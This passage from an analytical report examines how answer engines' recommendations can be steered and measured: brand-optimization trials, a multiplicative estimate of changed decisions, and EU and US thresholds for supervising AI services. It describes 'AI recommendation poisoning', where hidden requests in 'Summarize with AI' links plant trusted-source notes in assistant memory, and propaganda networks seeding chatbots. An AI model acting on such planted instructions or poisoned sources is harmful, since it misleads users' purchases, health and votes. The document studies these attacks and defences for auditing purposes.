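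The researchers then let more of the invented brands use the same kind of claim. The table's last column shows the recommendations the well-known brand lost, divided among the brands that optimized.

| Invented brands that optimized | Recommendations for the well-known brand | Average share for each optimizing brand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
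| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

On the paper's payoff scale, the gain from optimizing fell from +0.802 when one brand optimized to +0.007 when all nine did. But a brand that stopped alone would have done worse, because invented brands that didn't optimize while others did got no recommendations in 1,414 trials. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each brand does better by optimizing, but they all gain almost nothing when everyone does it.

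This is a serious problem for the first stage of the measurement. An experiment in which one brand optimizes would show an effect of 80 points, but if the whole industry did the same, the models would recommend the well-known brand almost as often as before. Any report of the effect therefore has to include what rivals are publishing.

The models in these trials read a list of products and didn't search the web. When the researchers added a simple search step that passed on only five of the ten products, the well-known brand was never among them and got no recommendations. Commercial engines use more elaborate searches, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size. *C-SEO Bench* also found that gains fell as more competitors optimized.

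### Measuring the first stage on a live service

Researchers could invent several dozen products, publish pages about a random half of them and ask a live engine the same questions about all of them for several weeks. The other half would serve as a control, including for updates to the engine's model. The researchers would need to keep the pages from misleading real shoppers. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier study that put manipulated text on the researchers' own test websites and limited the engines' searches to those sites.

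The researchers would have to ask every question many times. When Chen and Koudas sent the OpenAI model the same question twice in a day, its search queries overlapped by 2.7% and the pages it cited by 15%. Wen and colleagues found that Gemini models cited a different set of websites every time someone reworded a question. Results also go out of date. After two weeks, 40% of the variation in citations between pages on the same website persisted, and after ten weeks only 14% did.

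Counting citations can mislead. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) instead records whether the assistant endorses the outsider's content as a recommendation. This measure is closer to what affects people's decisions, since Iannelli and Ai found that people searched for a brand more after a recommendation than after a passing mention. It also counts brands that the model names without citing a page about them.

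### From the answer to the person

Fewer studies cover the second stage, because most research on optimization stops at the answer. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 participants saw mock search pages about debated health issues. The pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. The summaries shifted participants' attitudes towards the side they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Those that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either.

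The quarter of a standard deviation is measured against having no summary. If an outsider's content turns a summary of harms into a summary of benefits, the effect is about 0.52 standard deviations, the difference between the two groups. If a campaign does this in one answer in 20, its average effect on everyone who asks is 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.026 standard deviations.

By the usual rule of thumb, a single experiment would need about 24,000 people per group to detect an effect that small. The second stage needs about 60 per group to detect an effect of 0.52. The first stage needs only repeated queries, which Wen and colleagues expect to cost $50 to $300 for an audit through developer interfaces. The two-stage method is much cheaper, but an error in either stage carries over when the two results are multiplied.

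The two effects are probably related. Summaries that stressed benefits were more persuasive to people who knew less about the issue, and outsiders may also find it easier to change answers about little-known subjects. Chen and Koudas found that the odds of the OpenAI model naming a small software vendor were nearly 40 times higher when a cited third-party page named that vendor, compared with four times higher for large internet providers. If outsiders have the most effect on answers where readers know least, multiplying the overall averages understates their influence. Wording also matters. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that detailed, moderately confident answers changed beliefs most. The second experiment should therefore use real answers from the first stage.

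### Planted recommendations

Some companies go beyond optimizing their pages and insert instructions into a person's assistant. In a report on "AI recommendation poisoning", Microsoft (2026) describes websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that contain a hidden request. Clicking the button opens an assistant, which may summarize the page and also store a note to treat the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests like this from 31 companies in links sent by email. All the companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one security vendor.

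These figures count attempts. Microsoft says the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but it doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the note. Microsoft's example of the danger, a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, is hypothetical.

An auditor who tests an assistant with a new account would miss this influence, because it exists only in the memory the assistant keeps for users who clicked. The auditor could instead click such a button from one test account, leave an identical account alone and compare their recommendations over the following weeks. If the notes have similar effects, multiplying the difference by the share of users who have such a note would give the change in answers across the service, but only the operator can easily find that share. Wen and colleagues also mention a 2026 case in China in which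 assistants allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products after outsiders had seeded content about them.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, called the practice "LLM grooming" and, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), warned that the network seemed to target chatbots more than individual readers. The project's researchers describe this more cautiously as the network's "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

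NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's narratives in a third of its tests. The tests used false claims from the network, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary questions about Ukraine. The DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that chatbots' answers included content from the network without mentioning its links to Russia. Riddle, a publication about Russia, describes an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in which questions about NATO or peace talks produced links to pro-Kremlin sources far more often than questions about refugees. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek cited propaganda outlets more often than Gemini did. The institute's researchers concluded that propaganda gets into answers most easily where reliable information is scarce.

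None of these studies measures how much the network changed chatbots' answers. The network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so chatbots might have picked up some of the same claims without it. An estimate would have to compare answers when the engine can retrieve the network's pages with answers when it can't, which a firm could do by blocking the sites for a random share of searches. But blocking the sites wouldn't remove claims already in the model's training data. The studies also didn't measure whether readers believed the answers.

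### Defences and their side effects

Microsoft says it filters known types of malicious request, separates users' instructions from outside content and lets users see and delete what Copilot has stored. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. That suggests the measures work against known requests, but Microsoft gives no success rate.

Defences against optimized pages have been measured better, though only in offline tests. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, gave five leading models ten web pages with each question, including one that an automated method had rewritten to attract citations. The models used the rewritten page in 50.3% of answers, but this overstates the gain from rewriting because they would have used some of the original pages too. Telling the models to watch for manipulated sources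 reduced the rate only to 47.0%, and a filter for unnatural text had almost no effect.

The researchers' own defence reduced it to 6.2%. The defence combines a ranking model, trained to place original pages above rewritten versions, with written guidance for the answering model on how to judge sources. The models still used about as much material from the other pages as they did without the defence. If the pages that got through were as persuasive as before, the outsider's effect on people would fall by the same proportion, about 88%.

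But the rewritten pages stayed factually consistent with the originals, so the defence penalizes a style of presentation rather than falsehood. The test doesn't show what happens when an honest publisher adds accurate statistics to make a page more useful. The page might look like an attack and drop in the ranking.

Detection faces the same difficulty. *GEO-Bench* (2026) used a language model to spot manipulated text, with a threshold at which it wrongly flagged 6% of unedited originals. The model caught about three-quarters of the edits that added quotations or statistics but only 10% of those that adopted an authoritative tone. At that rate of false flags, an engine that consulted 26 pages per question, as in Chen and Koudas's test, would wrongly flag one or two of them on average.

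Labels could help with content that is accurate but paid for. Wen and colleagues propose labelling any answer that relies on a page with clear signs of a commercial link, such as sponsorship markers or affiliate links. Requiring clear signs avoids labelling honest pages, but a company could escape the label by hiding its payment.

### When optimization is ordinary marketing

Much of this work makes pages better. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) found that engines can fail to cite a page because its code is faulty or because they cut it off before the relevant part. Fixing these problems gives readers a source they would otherwise have missed. Pages that answer people's questions are also more useful, and answering those questions was the only kind of improvement consistently associated with more citations in Chen and Koudas's study.

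Optimization can also help small companies with good products. With no other information, the models in Chu and Hou's trials always chose the famous brand, but they chose an invented brand about 97% of the time when its specifications were clearly better. A newcomer can therefore improve its chances by publishing its real test results, and a rule against all optimization would protect established brands.

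The clinical evidence in the same trials was invented, and it swayed the models as much as an extra 0.17 stars in the ratings. Wen and colleagues distinguish honest optimizers, who keep their claims true and verifiable, from malicious ones, who fabricate statistics and endorsements. The distinction is sensible, but an engine that can't verify claims will reward both kinds, so the optimizer's motive matters less than the engine's response.

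Researchers could adapt the test for truth-tracking belief change to measure how well an answer engine distinguishes real test results from invented ones. They would publish pages about test products, randomly assigning each product real or invented results. If real results raised a product's recommendation rate by 20 percentage points and invented results raised it by 18, a publisher would gain almost as much by inventing a test as by running one.

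## Combining the effects into a figure for a whole service

An experiment measures how a changed answer affects the people who read it. Most users of an assistant will never read that answer, so a figure for the whole service requires estimating how many would and how much of the effect would remain.

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and its operator could make it recommend one particular home insurer. In a year, 20% of users ask about home insurance. The change would alter the answer for 60% of them, because the rest only want a term explained or would hear about that insurer anyway. Among people whose answer changes, the share who buy from the insurer rises by 12 percentage points, and half of these extra customers are still with it a year later. The number of lasting changes is

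$$D = N \times q \times c \times e \times r = 100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.12 \times 0.5 = 720{,}000$$

$N$ is the service's reach, $q$ the share of users who ask about the matter, $c$ the share of those users whose answer the action would change, $e$ the effect on them, and $r$ the share of the effect that lasts. In the example, 20 million people ask, 12 million get a different answer, 1.44 million choose differently and 720,000 stay with the new choice, which is 0.72% of all users. This is a lower bound on the operator's performative power over its users' choice of insurer, since the operator could take other actions with larger effects.

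The effect $e$ has to be a change in the share of people who decide differently, not a shift on an attitude scale. It also has to apply to people who would have asked the question themselves. Most experiments assign a topic to paid participants, who may care about it less and be easier to persuade.

### How wide the range becomes

The analyst would not know any of the five factors exactly. The table gives invented low and high values for each and shows how the result changes when only that factor varies.

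| Factor | Low | Central | High | Lasting changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 90 million | 100 million | 110 million | 648,000 to 792,000 |
| Share who ask | 10% | 20% | 30% | 360,000 to 1.08 million |
| Share whose answer changes | 30% | 60% | 90% | 360,000 to 1.08 million |
| Effect on those people | 2 points | 12 points | 20 points | 120,000 to 1.2 million |
| Share that lasts | 15% | 50% | 75% | 216,000 to 1.08 million |

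With every factor at its low value, the total is 8,100 decisions, or 0.009 points of all users. With every factor at its high value, the total is 550 times as large, at about 4.5 million decisions, or 4 points.

All five factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. If the errors are unrelated and each range covers 90% of the plausible values, the ranges combine approximately as

$$\text{ratio of high to low} = \exp\sqrt{\sum_k (\ln \rho_k)^2}$$

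where $\rho_k$ is the high value of factor $k$ divided by its low value. This formula treats errors as multiplicative, so that half the true value is as likely as double. The ratio comes to about 25, with a range of roughly 40,000 to 950,000 decisions. The effect on each person accounts for about half of the uncertainty and reach for less than 1% of it.

Even if a large experiment narrowed the estimated effect to between 10 and 14 points, the figure for the whole service would still span a tenfold range, because the other factors would be as uncertain as before. The operator could get the share of users who ask from its own records, which is much cheaper than another trial.

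### What is known about real services

Firms publish reach more often than any other factor. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). It had about 900 million in February, according to the list in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), so a reach figure can be a quarter too low within a year. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports more than a billion users for Google's Gemini app. That count is monthly and includes people who open the app only once a month, so a weekly count would be lower.

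PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives Google's own figures of more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than 1 billion for AI Mode. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google is merging both with ordinary search. Separate counts may therefore soon mean little.

It is harder to find out how many people ask about a given topic. OpenAI classifies a monthly sample of a million messages from consumer accounts. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that in September 2026 practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages, writing 21.4% and seeking information 20.2%. Seeking information includes facts, recipes and products, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many messages were about shopping. An earlier paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers, which used the same classifier instructions,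 put information seeking at 24% in mid-2025. OpenAI's current series gives 18.3% for June 2025, and OpenAI has not explained the difference.

These are shares of messages, but the chain requires shares of people. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* reports shares of both conversations and people, based on a year of ChatGPT conversations that an opt-in panel of Americans shared with researchers. About 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law, but 47% of people had at least one. Using the first figure in place of the second would make the result six times too small. For health, the figures were 10.2% of conversations (counting only those mainly about health) and 49% of people.

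The number of people who ask ChatGPT about politics can't be found by multiplying its 1.2 billion users by 47%, which would give 564 million. The 47% comes from a panel of American volunteers and covers a year, while the 1.2 billion covers a week. Also, 53% of the political conversations concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, which has little to do with choosing a candidate.

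Surveys also cover people who don't use ChatGPT. In Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*, a September 2025 survey, 53% of US adults said they never used language models to inform themselves about politics, and about 24% said they did so at least once a week. Pollsters rarely ask about political use, as Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* points out.

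The evidence on health is better. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that 34% of US adults used chatbots for health, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. The 15% figure is more useful because it concerns a decision that a chatbot's answer could change.

The share of answers that an action could alter depends on the service. A new rule for AI Overviews affects only searches that show one. Aral and colleagues found AI Overviews on 58% of health queries worldwide in 2025 but only 13% of shopping queries, and Xu and colleagues found them less often on politically sensitive topics. A change to an assistant could affect every reply, because the assistant writes them all.

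The analyst has to take the last two factors from experiments in simulated services, because nobody appears to have published either one for ordinary users of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The table's low value for the share that lasts, 15%, is roughly how much of the AI's effect remained when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed people again months later.

The chain also assumes that people have to ask. OpenAI's new agents, called dots, act without a prompt, for example by pointing out something in a user's email that she may have missed. An operator can decide how often such an agent raises a subject, so it can change the share of people who "ask", and that share belongs in the action set.

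### Who is affected, and how often

An average can hide a small group that the change affects very strongly. Suppose that 2% of the 12 million people who get a different answer about insurance have just had a claim refused and are anxious to find cover. The new answer moves them by 60 points and everyone else by 11. The average is still 12. A trial with 1,000 people per version would include only about 20 anxious people per version, so its estimate for them would have a margin of error of about 30 points. Researchers would have to recruit more of these people specifically, so they would need to know in advance whom to look for.

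The people who ask most may also differ from those whom answers influence most. In Pew Research Center's survey, 44% of college graduates used chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people with no more than a high school education. Aral and colleagues cite an experiment in which references made people with less education trust AI search results more than others did. If the same is true of health advice, multiplying the overall averages would overstate the total and understate the effect on less educated people who ask. The analyst should run the chain separately for each education group. The analyst should also separate people by income, because 22% of adults gave low cost as a reason for using chatbots for health, and some of them may have no doctor to check the answer with.

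Repeated use is another problem, because the chain counts each user once. The 300 ChatGPT users studied by Karnam and colleagues averaged 461 conversations each over about two years. The study chose heavy users, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people in general use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, over time. Suppose each conversation about food changes what 2% of people buy, and everyone has 20 such conversations a year. Over the year, the conversations affect 2% of users if the same people are susceptible every time, and 40% if different people are affected each time. A trial that covers one conversation can't distinguish these cases.

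The number of changed decisions can exceed the number of people who change them. Someone who asks about 20 purchases can choose differently on all 20, but a voter has only one vote in each race, however often she asks about it.

### People who influence one another

People who change their minds may persuade others. If each person who moved to the recommended insurer brought along an average of 0.2 others, who did the same in turn, the total would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, to 900,000. The total could also shrink if the insurer raised its prices in response to the new customers. Ordinary trials miss both effects because they assume non-interference, meaning that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome.

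Researchers can measure some of this by changing the answers for 10% of users in some towns and 80% in others, choosing the towns at random. They would then compare people in the two sets of towns whose own answers stayed the same. Any difference between these people must come from the changes to other people's answers. This design captures effects that spread through conversations between neighbours or through local shops, but it misses those that come from nationwide price changes.

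### One model behind several services

Google's AI Overviews use a custom version of Gemini, and the Gemini app also runs on Gemini. They have 2.5 billion and 1 billion monthly users, but adding those figures would count everyone who uses both twice. Many other companies build their own products on Gemini. Rijo reports that their traffic reached nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute, but the people who use those products don't appear in Google's user counts. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the action is a change to one service or to the underlying model. If it is a change to the model, reach is the number of different people across all the services, and the share whose answer changes will vary by service because each company adds its own instructions.

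Shared models also make it more likely that many people will make the same mistake at once, and the chain can't show this. Suppose 10,000 people ask whether they can safely take two medicines together, and the chance of a wrong answer is 1%. If the errors are independent, about 100 people get a wrong answer, rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. But if everyone gets the same answer, with a 1% chance that an update has made it wrong, usually nobody is misled and occasionally all 10,000 are. The average is 100 in both cases, but a hospital can plan for about 100 misled people, while 10,000 at once could fill its emergency department in a day.

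Several findings suggest that real errors are at least partly shared. Aral and colleagues found less variety in AI search answers than in traditional results in every subject they tested. People also don't reliably catch the errors. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people did not consistently check what chatbots told them. In Rutgers University's panel, users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and mentioned an outside source in 0.36%. Some may have checked elsewhere without telling ChatGPT, so these figures probably understate how often people check.

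An analyst can report a bad case alongside the average, such as the number of people misled if the most widely used model gives a wrong answer to a question for a week. Estimating this number requires only the model's reach, the share of its users who ask the question in a week, and the share of those who act on the answer.

### Purchases, beliefs and health on one scale

Nobody can add up changes in purchases, beliefs and health decisions without a common unit, and every candidate has a flaw.

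Researchers often convert effects into standard deviations. A 10-point shift is 0.67 standard deviations on a question where ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, and 0.33 where they have one of 30. The same shift counts twice as much on the first question only because people agreed more to begin with.

Effects on insurance choices can be measured in money, and health economists have ways to put a price on a missed diagnosis, but a vote has no price. Measuring in money also gives more weight to a change by someone who spends a lot than to the same change by someone who spends little.

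The most practical unit is the number of people who decide differently, as in the insurance example. It works for purchases, votes and visits to a doctor. For beliefs it requires a cutoff, such as the midpoint of an agreement scale, and the result depends heavily on where people start. On a 100-point scale, a 12-point shift takes nobody past 50 if everyone starts at 30, but takes everyone past it if they start at 45. Even for decisions, the count doesn't reflect how much each one matters, so 720,000 people changing detergent count the same as 720,000 deciding against seeing a doctor.

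Another problem with adding performative power over purchases to performative power over votes is that the answer that moves purchases most may do nothing to votes. If one action moves purchases by 12 points and a different one moves votes by 12 points, the sum is 24, but the firm can achieve that only if it can take both actions at once. Any total should add up the effects of a single action.

### An index or a profile

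An index combines the separate figures into one number using weights, and a profile lists them side by side. The choice can decide which of two services looks worse. The invented figures below give the change in decisions, in percentage points of all users.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Which detergent people buy | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Whom they vote for | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whether they see a doctor | 0.1 | 0.9 |
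| Index with equal weights | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Index with weights of 1, 5 and 10 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Assistant A has the higher index if all decisions count equally, and Assistant B does if votes and doctor's visits count for more. An index is easier to follow from year to year and gives a firm less room to advertise only its best result. But a firm can lower its index without reducing the effects that matter most. If Assistant A halved its effect on detergent, its equal-weight index would fall from 1.4 to 0.8, even though its effects on votes and health stayed the same.

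With a profile, the auditor doesn't have to choose weights, but every row needs its own experiment, and each experiment adds a chance of a false alarm. If there are 20 rows with independent tests, and each test has the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a service with no effect on anything would still have a 64% chance of at least one apparent effect. The auditor can set a stricter standard for each row, but would then miss more of the small effects.

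The profile is the better starting point, because readers can calculate an index from it but can't recover it from an index. Each row should state the action, the period and the range for each factor, with a separate figure for the most strongly affected group. Anyone who needs to rank services can then apply several sets of weights. If the order changes, as it does for these two assistants, the ranking depends on a judgement about how much a vote matters compared with a detergent purchase.

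## Supervising services by user count or by measured influence

A regulator has to choose which services to supervise before anyone has drawn up such a profile for any of them. The European Union chooses by user count. Its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, reserves its strictest duties for services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, over six months. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates the services that reach this threshold.

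A designated service must assess its systemic risks, meaning risks to society as a whole, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children. It must then reduce those risks and pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. It must also give approved researchers access to data and keep a public archive of its advertisements. The Commission can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for violations. Search Engine Journal put total fines at 870 million euros by the end of August 2026, including 550 million against the marketplace AliExpress.

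### How ChatGPT became a search engine

OpenAI publishes a count of EU users for ChatGPT's web search feature. The count was 11.2 million in October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million, and the Commission confirmed that it was considering designation. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, when the latest count was 159.1 million.

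The ten-month delay was over a legal question and had little to do with the user count. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains that the question was whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results in any format. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it responds to prompts in several ways, "including by searching the web".

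The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead, like a social network or a marketplace. Platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this label would have implied that a chatbot's answers are someone else's content.

How EU law treats a chatbot also depends on where the firm puts it. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) found the same problem with Copilot inside Bing, Gemini among Google's services and ChatGPT on its own. All three do similar work for users, but EU law treats them differently.

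Search Engine Journal counted four months from the announcement, which would put the deadline in December, but the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027. The user count has kept rising. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts it at 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

### What lies outside the count

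Both figures cover only people who used ChatGPT's search, so someone who asks for advice and gets an answer the model wrote without looking anything up isn't counted. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls the search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users.

The duties may have the same gap. Stan writes that a request to name the candidates in a local election should now fall under the Act, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. For anyone worried about steering, the conversation matters more, since a list of names is unlikely to change many votes.

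Vermeulen and Lemoine think the duties could extend to ChatGPT's chat function, because the Act also requires a service to assess its "related systems". They also note that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. The question will probably stay open until the Commission begins to supervise ChatGPT.

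The boundary would be awkward for anyone measuring steering capacity. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT which candidate suits her, and it answers without searching. She then asks about that candidate's record, and it searches the web. The second reply is within scope and the first may not be, although the first probably prompted her second question. OpenAI also controls how often ChatGPT searches. An update that made it search less would reduce the user count and the supervised part of the service, even if ChatGPT's influence stayed the same. An auditor should therefore measure the effect of whole conversations.

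### The threshold in court

Zalando, a fashion retailer, is one of two online shops that have challenged their designations. It sells its own stock and other sellers' goods on the same pages, and only the other sellers' goods make it a platform in law. Zalando estimated from those sellers' share of sales that about 30 million people used that part of the shop. The Commission counted all 83 million users, because Zalando couldn't tell which of them had seen the other sellers' offers. The General Court of the European Union accepted this (*The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation*, 2025).

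Zalando's user count is therefore too high and ChatGPT's is too low. Zalando's includes people who may never have seen the part of the service that the law covers, while ChatGPT's leaves out people who use the part most likely to change their minds.

Zalando has appealed to the EU's highest court. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds of appeal, including that the lower court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof.

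Amazon admitted that it had more than 45 million users but challenged the rule that uses size as a proxy for risk. It lost in the General Court of the European Union's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), which deals with several objections to that approach.

Amazon argued that dangerous and counterfeit goods are more common on small marketplaces. The judges replied that even if large marketplaces had checked their goods well so far, they could expose a great many people to illegal goods in future. Their argument, like the one behind performative power, is about what a platform could do.

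Amazon also proposed using "qualitative" criteria, as EU telecommunications law does. The Commission had considered criteria such as a platform's effect on society and the economy, but rejected them because judging each case separately would take longer, cost more and make the law less certain. Amazon didn't dispute the extra time and cost, and the judges thought the longer process would delay the duties themselves.

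Amazon also objected that a service can reach most people in one country without coming near 45 million users, although some risks, such as those to elections, are national. The judges answered that Amazon hadn't explained why such risks were only national, since the EU has a democratic process too, and that a service in one country is less likely to create risks for the whole EU. This is their least convincing answer if the worry is about votes, because Hungary has fewer than ten million people, and a chatbot that advised every voter there would have less than a quarter of the users needed for designation.

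The judges asked only whether the threshold was "manifestly inappropriate", because lawmakers have wide discretion in this field. Their ruling therefore establishes that a user count is a lawful proxy for risk, but not how good a proxy it is.

### Computing power and revenue

The EU's AI Act applies a different test to the models behind these services. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it, though the developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below that level, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, tools and reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

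The AI Act thus combines a fixed numerical threshold with the case-by-case judgement that lawmakers rejected for the Digital Services Act. Developers of designated models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess.

The computing power used to train a model is a weak guide to how much it can influence people. Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that matched the older GPT-4o in the *Science* study after special training, took about a tenth of the AI Act's computing threshold to train.

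California uses revenue as well. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than 500 million dollars in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act has a similar revenue test. Revenue is a reasonable sign that a company can afford to comply, but it doesn't indicate how many decisions the company could change. California's law is also aimed at disasters, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, so it wasn't meant to cover a service that shifts votes.

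### Two services in the wrong order

Suppose a large assistant has 159 million EU users, about as many as ChatGPT search had when the Commission designated it. In an election year, 10% of them ask it about their vote, and its operator could change how 2% of those people vote. A health assistant has 5 million users, 60% of whom ask which treatment to choose, and its operator could change the choice of 15% of them. If the effects last, the numbers of changed decisions are

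$$159{,}000{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.02 = 318{,}000$$

$$5{,}000{,}000 \times 0.60 \times 0.15 = 450{,}000$$

The health assistant changes about 40% more decisions with about 3% of the users. If a small company built it on a model rented from a large developer, none of the three laws would put its strictest duties on that company.

| | Large assistant with its own model | Health assistant with a rented model |
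|---|---|---|
| Decisions its operator could change | 318,000 | 450,000 |
| Digital Services Act: 45 million EU users | Covered | Not covered |
| AI Act: $10^{25}$ operations in training | Covered | Only the model's developer |
| California: $10^{26}$ operations and 500 million dollars | Covered | Only the model's developer |

The health assistant might still count as a medical device, which EU law regulates by purpose rather than number of users, but an equally small assistant for tenants or investors would not.

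Performative power also depends on the population over which it is averaged. Averaged over each service's own users, it is 0.2 percentage points for the large assistant and 9 for the health assistant. Averaged over the EU's 450 million people, it is 0.07 and 0.10 points. A regulator should use the whole-population average because it reflects both a service's reach and the strength of its effect. Ranking services by the average over their own users could put a chatbot that strongly influences only a hundred people at the top.

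The order of the two services depends on small differences. With OpenAI's newer count of 185.6 million, the large assistant would change 371,200 decisions, still fewer than the health assistant, but it would change more if its effect were 2.5 points instead of 2. If votes split about evenly, distinguishing those two effects would take a trial with roughly 160,000 people in each group. Measurement is a poor way to rank services whose totals are close, but it can still show that a small service belongs on the same list as a large one.

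### What a count does well

Regulators can easily obtain user counts, because companies have to publish them at least every six months. A company can also tell when it is approaching the threshold and prepare.

A user count is harder to dispute than an estimate of influence, but companies still dispute it. The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes how Technius, which operates the video site Stripchat, reported about 31 million users. Technius had removed duplicate visitors and then subtracted 49% for people who left after one page. The Commission rejected the 49% deduction because removing duplicates had already eliminated most such visits, and it arrived at about 62 million. Technius later changed its method and got 37 million, but the judges ruled in October 2026 that a figure produced after the designation couldn't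 undo it. They also ruled that the Act could lawfully leave the method of counting unspecified.

One service thus had three counts, some above the threshold and some below. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, reported 46.6 million users, so a count 4% lower would have kept it from being designated. But the highest count was only twice the lowest for Stripchat and just under three times the lowest for Zalando, while plausible estimates of the number of changed decisions in the insurance example differed by a factor of about 25. A company could also contest the list of actions, the outcome and the group of people studied, and each would give it grounds for appeal.

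A user count also sets an upper limit on influence, which experiments can't do. However persuasive an assistant is, it can't directly change the votes of more people than use it. But this limit is very loose, since a service just below the threshold could in theory change the decisions of nearly 45 million people, more than a hundred times the large assistant's figure.

The main weakness of a user count is that it doesn't reflect what a company does about its influence. The large assistant would still be over the threshold if its operator halved its steering capacity. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission can revoke a designation only once a service has stayed below 45 million users for a year.

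### Using the count to trigger a measurement

A regulator could use user counts to decide which services must measure their influence, then use the results to decide what else those services must do. The Digital Services Act already comes close to this by requiring designated services to identify their risks and then adopt measures "tailored to the specific systemic risks identified". But the services mostly identify those risks in written reports, and the Act doesn't require experiments.

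The reports show the problems with leaving the method to the companies. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that the reports were harder to compare in their third year. Meta, TikTok, Bing and Shein, among others, had changed how they score risks. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace "very low", although its auditor concluded that it hadn't shown its safeguards against illegal and counterfeit products to be effective enough. Several auditors declined to judge areas that the Commission or national regulators were already investigating, and Shein's auditor left out seven risks for this reason. A company that could choose its own steering test could also change it every year, and the figure might be missing for the services that worried the regulator most.

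The regulator should set the test, specifying which changes to make to the assistant, which decision to record and which population to study. It would also require companies to repeat the same test each year alongside any new ones.

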